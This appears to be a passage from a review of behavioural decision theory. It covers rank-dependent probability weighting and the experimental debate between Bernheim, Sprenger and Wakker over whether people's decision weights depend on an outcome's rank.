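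The theory gives up stochastic dominance under P. A prize of 90 on the known urn is worth 22.5, while a prize of 100 on the unknown urn is worth only 16, although P gives both the same chance of winning. This is hardly a mistake for someone who doubts P for the unknown urn. The person always prefers a trusted gamble to an untrusted one with the same estimated distribution if and only if every φ_X lies on or below φ.

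The trusted events also make it possible to separate doubt about P from dislike of risk. Without them, someone with linear utility who doubts P could make the same choices as someone with exponential utility who trusts it. Van Oosten and Wang present the varying distortions mainly as another way to look at their theory, and do not recommend them as a starting point for building models.

### Fit against prediction

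| Theory | What φ_X depends on | Stochastic dominance under P | Additive for comonotonic gambles, if U is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed φ | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest value over several distortions | The distribution of X | Yes | No |
| Disappointment aversion | The chance of falling below the gamble's own value | Yes | No |
| Salience theory | The payouts of X and of the alternative | No | No |
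| Van Oosten and Wang | The events on which X pays | Only where the person trusts P | Yes |

A distortion can change with the random variable without being flexible. Under disappointment aversion, the weights change with every gamble, but U and β determine all of them, whereas rank-dependent utility leaves a whole function φ to be estimated. The emptiness argument applies only if someone fits φ_X separately to each gamble after seeing the choices.

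Some evidence favours the restricted theories. *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (Camerer and Ho) fits disappointment aversion to data from nine studies, along with two theories that transform separate or cumulative probabilities. Each adds one parameter to expected utility, and all three fit much better than expected utility. But these results do not support disappointment aversion in particular, and Camerer and Ho also report widespread violations of betweenness, which disappointment aversion cannot accommodate. *Eliciting Gul's Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method* (Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt, 2007) suggests that few people have applied Gul's theory partly because there was no procedure for measuring its components.

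Other reasons to drop additivity have nothing to do with psychology. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2024) collects properties that additivity for comonotonic gambles rules out. One is elicitability, which means that the correct value minimizes the average of some score, so competing forecasts can be ranked by their past scores. The mean is elicitable because it minimizes the average squared error. Gul's value with linear utility is also elicitable, because it minimizes the average squared error when errors count 1 + β times if the outcome falls below the forecast. Statisticians call this value an expectile. The paper reports Johanna Ziegel's proof that expectiles are the only elicitable valuations that are coherent and depend only on the distribution, and that the mean is the only expectile that is additive for comonotonic gambles. It also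 cites Freddy Delbaen's result that a coherent valuation with this additivity can be consistent over time only if it is an ordinary mean under one measure.

However, a fixed φ makes predictions that none of the varying distortions except Van Oosten and Wang's can match. With a fixed φ, someone's values for threshold bets on X determine their values for all increasing functions of X, so an insurer's prices for separate layers add up to the price of the whole. With disappointment aversion and β = 1, the two layers of the gamble on 0, 50 and 100 are worth 16.7 and 5.6, a total of 22.2, while the whole gamble is worth 23.3. A dealer could buy the layers from two people with these preferences and sell them as one gamble to a third, for a riskless profit of up to 1.1. This is a serious defect in a method for setting prices, but in a description of how people choose, it is a prediction that an experimenter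 can check.

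## Whether people's decision weights depend on rank: the experiments

Experimenters have tested whether people's decision weights depend on rank, as a distorted expectation with a fixed φ requires. The main alternative is an older rule from psychology, which gives an outcome with probability p a weight w(p) regardless of its rank. Diecidue and Wakker proved that if people follow this rule with a nonlinear w, their weights cannot always sum to one, so in general no measure Q_X exists.

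Gambles with few outcomes can hide the difference between rank-independent and rank-dependent weights. Under Tversky and Kahneman's inverse-S function with γ = 0.61, a gamble whose best, middle and worst outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has rank-independent weights of 0.37, 0.32 and 0.32, which sum to 1.01. Its rank-dependent weights are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. Both sets look like probabilities, but they differ on the middle and worst outcomes. With ten equally likely outcomes, the rank-independent weights sum to 1.86, while the rank-dependent weights still sum to 1.

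In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman replaced their 1979 prospect theory with cumulative prospect theory, which uses rank-dependent weights. It treats gains much as rank-dependent utility does and weights losses separately. Most of the experiments below test this theory because it became the leading description of how people choose between gambles.

### Early tests

Experimenters usually estimate weights by asking people what sure amount they value as much as a gamble with two outcomes. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, argue that such answers cannot show whether weights depend on rank. In their *Supplement to “On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory”* (2020), they re-examine the answers that Tversky and Kahneman collected. A 90% chance of $50 gets an estimated weight of 0.74 if the other outcome is nothing, and 0.66 if it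 is $100. This apparent rank dependence relies on assuming utility functions with different curvature for the two estimates. With the same curvature for both, the second weight becomes 0.78, which is higher than the first.

Gambles with three outcomes allow a better test. In 1994 Wakker, Ido Erev and Elke Weber asked people to choose between two gambles. One paid 6 with probability 0.25 and 7 with probability 0.2, and the other paid 4.50 and 9 with the same probabilities. In the remaining 55% of cases both paid the same amount. Raising that amount from 0.50 to 3.50 leaves it the lowest payout, so rank-dependent weights stay the same and the theory predicts that nobody will switch. Raising it to 6.50 changes the ranks, so the theory allows switching. People switched about 40% of the time after either change. George Wu found similar rates in the same year.

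Bernheim and Sprenger object that random errors can produce this result even if rank dependence is true. Suppose someone slightly prefers the first gamble and chooses it 60% of the time. Two such choices disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. If the change of ranks makes the first gamble clearly better, so that the person always chooses it, a choice before the change and one after it disagree only 40% of the time. This person follows the theory but switches more often where it forbids switching than where it allows it. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence*, replies that every statistical test assumes some model of error, and that what matters is whether the model is plausible.

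### The equalizing reduction

Bernheim and Sprenger measured weights instead of counting switches. Their basic gamble pays a varying prize x with probability p, $24 with probability 0.3 and $18 otherwise. They raised the $24 prize by $5 and asked how much they could take off the $18 prize before the change stopped being attractive. They call this amount, k, the equalizing reduction. If utility is close to linear, the gain is 5 times the weight on $24 and the loss is k times the weight on $18, so

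k = 5 × (weight on $24) / (weight on $18).

When x is between $18 and $24, the $24 prize is the best outcome and has the rank-dependent weight φ(0.3). When x is above $29, it is the middle outcome and has weight φ(p + 0.3) − φ(p). The $18 prize is the worst in both cases, so its weight stays at 1 − φ(p + 0.3). Under rank dependence, k should change sharply when x passes $24. With Tversky and Kahneman's function and p = 0.4, the weight on $24 drops from 0.32 to 0.16, so k should roughly halve. With rank-independent weights, or under expected utility, k should not depend on x.

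In late 2014, 153 people from Stanford's subject pool took part. On each page, k increased from row to row, and the row where a subject switched gambles gave that subject's k. Bernheim and Sprenger used three values of x above $29 and three below $24. They paid each subject for one randomly chosen row, and subjects earned about $27 on average. The table shows the average k in dollars and the k of someone who maximizes the mean.

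| Chances of x, $24 and $18 | k with x below $24 | k with x above $29 | k for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 15 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The change of rank altered k, and hence the weights, by between −3% and +3%, and the estimates rule out changes above 7%. Bernheim and Sprenger also fitted φ to the same subjects' valuations of two-outcome gambles, and the fitted function implied changes of −22% to −46%. For about half the subjects the change was within 12% of zero, so the small average changes are not the result of optimists and pessimists offsetting each other.

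A linear φ would also keep k from changing with rank, but it would make k in the top row of the table three times k in the middle row, and k in the middle row twice k in the bottom row, whatever the shape of utility. The observed ratios are about 2.1 and 1.7. Under rank dependence, these ratios imply that φ is about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. But for k not to change with rank, φ must rise by the same amount from 0 to 0.3, from 0.1 to 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.6 to 0.9, as a straight line does. Bernheim and Sprenger conclude that people weight probabilities nonlinearly but ignore rank.

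### Without a shared prize

Subjects might have ignored x because both gambles in each row offered it with the same probability. Psychologists call this shortcut cancellation, and someone who ignores x cannot respond to its rank. Bernheim and Sprenger therefore ran another experiment with 84 Stanford subjects. In one gamble, they added $4 to x and subtracted k from each of the other prizes, $36 and $18, so that the two gambles had no prize in common. They varied x from $2 to $40, so it could be the worst, middle or best prize.

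An inverse-S function gives a middle outcome less weight than an extreme one with the same probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's function, linear utility and a 0.4 chance of x, k should be about $4.40 when x is the worst prize, $1.10 when it is in the middle and $2.30 when it is the best. The observed averages instead fell smoothly as x rose, as they would if an extra $4 mattered less on top of a larger prize. Only 4 of the 72 subjects who answered consistently showed the predicted dip in the middle for both sets of probabilities.

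### Splitting a prize

If weights ignore rank, people should sometimes choose dominated gambles. Bernheim and Sprenger tested this by asking people what sure amount they valued as much as a gamble that pays $30 with probability 0.4 and $20 with probability 0.6. They then split the $20 prize into two prizes, one slightly above $20 and one slightly below, each with probability 0.3. If weights ignore rank, then with Tversky and Kahneman's function as w and linear utility, the split raises the total weight on the prizes near $20 from 0.47 to 0.64, so the gamble's value should rise from $20.60 to $23.80. Under rank dependence, the value should hardly change.

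Splitting $20 into $20.50 and $19.50 lowered the average sure equivalent by 47 cents. Splitting the larger prize also lowered it, but by less. These answers suggest that subjects would violate dominance in the opposite direction from the one that rank-independent weights predict. If we raise the $19.50 prize to $20, the split gamble dominates the original. But an extra 50 cents with probability 0.3 would probably not make up for the 47 cents, so subjects would still value the split gamble less.

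Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people have rank-independent weights and also dislike gambles with many outcomes because such gambles are harder to understand. They call this dislike complexity aversion and regard the preference for certainty in Allais's choices as a special case of it. They admit that they chose this explanation after seeing a limited set of results.

Wakker counts three papers, including Bernheim and Sprenger's, that mostly find a dislike of additional outcomes, nine that mostly find the opposite and five with no clear tendency. Many of these studies describe the same gamble in two ways, for example by listing a 0.6 chance of $20 either once or as two chances of 0.3. Listing it twice usually raises its total weight. Bernheim and Sprenger found almost no difference when they tried this, so the effect may depend on how experimenters present the gambles.

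### A gamble worth 6.9

Wakker's strongest argument against rank-independent weights is a gamble with 100 equally likely outcomes. One pays nothing, and the other 99 pay slightly different amounts just above 1, up to 1.00099. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function gives each 0.01 chance a weight of about 0.055, so the weights on the 99 winning outcomes sum to 5.47. With Tversky and Kahneman's utility function, x^0.88, the gamble is as good as a sure 6.9, almost seven times the most it can pay. With rank-dependent weights, the winning outcomes together get φ(0.99), or 0.91, and the gamble is worth about 0.9.

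The example does not show that weights depend on rank, because dividing the rank-independent weights by their total would also bring the value back within the range of the payouts. Bernheim and Sprenger also consider this version, but it predicts that splitting the $30 prize should raise the gamble's value, which did not happen. Complexity aversion is not an obvious remedy either, because the penalty would have to remove about six sevenths of the value of Wakker's gamble, while Bernheim and Sprenger observed a penalty of 47 cents on a gamble worth over $20. Wakker (2022) argues in an online appendix that complexity aversion cannot prevent the violations of dominance.

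### Shortcuts and small stakes

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, argue that Bernheim and Sprenger measured subjects' shortcuts instead of their preferences. Subjects in the main experiment faced 980 rows of choices, most of them between two nearly identical gambles. Choosing meant weighing a 30% chance of a few extra dollars against a chance of losing a few. The philosopher Frank Ramsey foresaw this difficulty in an essay published in 1931. Small stakes keep utility close to linear, but people are reluctant "to bother about trifles".

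They also point out that x was in the leftmost column on every page, which made it easy to ignore. In 1997 Elke Weber and Britt Kirsner found more rank dependence when people priced each gamble separately than when they chose between two gambles. The gambles were similar in both tasks, and Weber and Kirsner attributed the difference to cancellation.

Cancellation cannot explain the experiment with no shared prize. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that subjects there used another shortcut, treating the two reduced prizes as a single event, "lose k otherwise". Someone who did only this would not respond to x, yet the average k fell steadily as x rose. Subjects could still have used the shortcut and adjusted somewhat for x. But any explanation based on shortcuts also has to account for why the answers imply about the same nonlinear probability weighting as subjects' valuations of simple gambles.

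Abdellaoui and colleagues also say that the main experiment tested for rank dependence where it is weakest. Weights change little when an outcome moves from the middle to the top, and several studies find the opposite of the change an inverse-S curve predicts. The effects are larger when an outcome becomes the worst. This criticism of the main experiment is fair, but the experiment without a shared prize also tested the worst rank.

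The critics' other objections affect the results less. Wakker says that the method needs nearly linear utility, while Bernheim and Sprenger claim that it works for utility of any shape. But if utility is the square root of money, the predicted change in k at p = 0.4 is almost the same as with nearly linear utility, and Abdellaoui and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume near-linearity. Wakker also objects that Bernheim and Sprenger used the wrong formula for the 1979 version of prospect theory, in which people set aside the lowest payout and weight only the possible gains above it. With either formula, the weights on $24 and $18 do not change when x passes $24, so the main prediction is the same.

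### The replications of 2022

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the main experiment online with 697 subjects. They displayed the gambles visually and had subjects draw 18 times from each distribution to learn the chances. They also included gambles in which x was the worst prize, and versions in which x differed by $1 between the two gambles, so the gambles shared no prize. In most conditions, subjects stated one value instead of working through a long list, which reduced fatigue.

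The probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 throughout. The table gives the change in k when x moved from the middle rank to the top. The changes are differences in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when they are small. Tversky and Kahneman's function predicts a change of about −66%.

| Size of the prizes | Amount added | Share of subjects paid | Change in k | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
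| As before (list) | $5 | 1 in 5 | +2% | 5 |
| As before (stated value) | $5 | 1 in 5 | +3% | 6 |
| Four times | $5 | 1 in 20 | −9% | 6 |
| Four times | $5 | None | −2% | 8 |
| Four times | $20 | 1 in 20 | +15% | 7 |
| Sixteen times | $5 | None | +8% | 8 |
| Sixteen times | $80 | None | −3% | 6 |

Across all conditions, the change was +1%, with a standard error of 3. Changes were also small when x became the worst prize, where Abdellaoui and colleagues expected more rank dependence.

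Wakker objects that most of the conditions increased the prizes but not the difference between the two gambles, which is what gives people a reason to think. Only the condition that added $20 offered a larger difference for real money, and Wakker noticed a possible rank effect there. The change is positive, so the middle outcome has more weight than the best one, as with a convex φ, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's function gives the best outcome more. But the change is about two standard errors from zero, which is about what we would expect from the largest of seven chance fluctuations. With $80 at stake the effect disappeared, though those choices were hypothetical.

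Wakker also criticizes the study for treating a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. This would be a serious problem if the estimates were imprecise, but the range within two standard errors of the pooled result is about −5% to +7%. That range excludes the standard prediction by a wide margin, though it doesn't exclude a weak dependence on rank.

### The exchange of 2023 and 2024

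Bernheim and Sprenger replied in 2023 in the journal that had published Wakker's criticism. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (Wakker, 2024) quotes and disputes their reply point by point. According to this hostile account, their main complaint was that Wakker had misunderstood their evidence of nonlinear weighting.

Wakker argued that gambles with a single nonzero prize cannot separate weights from utility. If φ(p)u(x) fits someone's choices, φ(p)²u(x)² fits them equally well, because squaring does not change which gamble has the higher value. Bernheim and Sprenger replied that their test of nonlinearity uses the changes in k between the rows of the first table above, not gambles of this kind. Wakker conceded that he had not noted this, but blamed the original paper for being unclear.

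In a 2024 note, Wakker also interprets the result as a splitting effect, in which dividing an outcome in two changes its total weight. Psychologists had already found many such effects, so Wakker disputes that the result is new, but accepts that the answers violate cumulative prospect theory if they express preferences.

The two sides also disagree about which earlier experiment had larger stakes. Bernheim and Sprenger said their payoff differences were similar to those in a study by Diecidue, Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg (2007). Wakker had stated that study's amounts in euros but has since corrected them to Dutch guilders. After this correction, the study's average payoff difference was worth about $13 in 2021, compared with $5 in most of the paid conditions of the 2022 study and $20 in one.

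### Evidence for rank dependence

Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg used equalizing reductions thirteen years before Bernheim and Sprenger. They used events with unknown probabilities and compensated for an improvement in one gamble by improving the other rather than worsening the same one. They developed a visual display in pilot studies, asked pilot subjects how they had decided, and added filler questions to discourage shortcuts. They found that decision weights changed with rank, as the theory predicts.

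But Wakker reports that two of the study's six tests found violations. Under rank dependence, the best event has the same weight whether the remaining events all pay one amount or pay different amounts, and in those two tests the weights differed. Weights therefore depended on rank and on something else, such as the number of different payouts.

Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang (2016) looked for rank-dependent weights in stock market data, treating each share's last 60 monthly returns as a gamble with 60 equally likely outcomes. Rank-independent weights are then all equal, so they order shares as expected utility does with the same utility function. Rank-dependent weights with an inverse-S shape favour shares that occasionally had very high returns. Shares with a high rank-dependent value earned lower returns afterwards, as they would if investors overpaid for them, and rank-dependent value predicted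 returns much better than expected utility did. The result depends on the assumption that investors judge shares by their past monthly returns.

### Weights that respond to more than rank

Tversky and Kahneman suspected in 1992 that weights also depend on "the number, the spacing and the level of outcomes". They doubted that a theory with all these effects would be worth its extra complexity. Wakker has collected 59 reported violations of prospect theory and considers some of them more damaging than Bernheim and Sprenger's.

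In 1996 Michael Birnbaum and William McIntosh moved a common outcome past the others, much as Bernheim and Sprenger did later, and found that an outcome's weight fell when it moved from the middle to either end. Humphrey and Verschoor found the same among small farmers in Uganda. These weights do depend on rank, but they require a φ that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Simple gambles usually produce the opposite, an inverse-S shape, so one φ cannot fit both sets of results.

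In 2009, Mark Machina published an example that challenges rank-dependent weights of any shape when probabilities are unknown. Suppose an urn holds 50 balls that are red or yellow and 50 that are black or green, with the split within each group unknown.

| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

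In a Choquet integral, A beats B exactly when the capacity of yellow exceeds that of black, because the other layers are identical. C beats D under the same condition. But D is A with the colours in reverse order, and C is B in reverse, so someone who treats the two halves of the urn alike and prefers A to B must also prefer D to C. Both requirements hold only if the person is indifferent within each pair. L'Haridon and Placido tested the example in 2010 and found that many people are not indifferent. Rank-dependent weights cannot capture the fact that B guarantees 40 if the ball is red or yellow and leaves all the ambiguity in the other half of the urn, while A spreads the ambiguity over both halves.

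The economist Ryan Oprea tested whether such weights have anything to do with risk. He gave subjects tasks that were described like gambles but paid the gamble's mean for certain, so valuing them required only arithmetic. Subjects still overvalued prizes with small weights and undervalued prizes with large ones, as they did with real gambles. Some subjects may have mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles, which would produce the same pattern. But if the pattern comes from difficulty in combining numbers, an inverse-S φ estimated from simple gambles partly reflects calculation errors. We would then expect the weights to change with how experimenters present the gamble, as they do in the studies that describe one gamble in two ways.

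### A design that could settle the dispute

Gambles with five equally likely prizes would give a sharper test than gambles with three. Any rank-independent rule gives equally likely prizes the same weight, so there is no need to estimate w. With Tversky and Kahneman's function, the rank-dependent weights are 0.26, 0.11, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.39 from best to worst. Suppose the prizes are $20, $50, $80, $110 and $140, and the experimenter asks what increase in the $140 prize would be as good as an extra $20 on the $80 prize. With linear utility, the answer is $20 if weights don't depend on rank and about $8 if they follow this function. If utility flattens as money grows, the answer rises, so flattening utility cannot explain the lower answer that an inverse-S function gives.

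The same comparison can't distinguish a pessimist from someone whose utility flattens quickly, because both need a larger increase in the top prize. To separate them, the experimenter has to move one prize past another and look for a jump, as Bernheim and Sprenger did. The differences should be at least $20 in real money, with few enough questions that subjects give each one some thought. The two options should have no prize in common. Weber and Kirsner's results suggest asking half the subjects to price gambles and the other half to choose between them. A riskless version of each task would show how much of the weighting comes from arithmetic.

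Testing the standard prediction takes fewer subjects than detecting weaker effects. With the precision of the $20 condition in 2022, about 150 subjects would give an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 15%, while a handful would be enough for a change of 66%. In 2023 Wakker mentioned that Hirshman and Wu were preparing a replication that would correct the faults he saw in the original. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on the stakes, the display and the size of change that counts as rank dependence, because they rejected each other's earlier results on those points.
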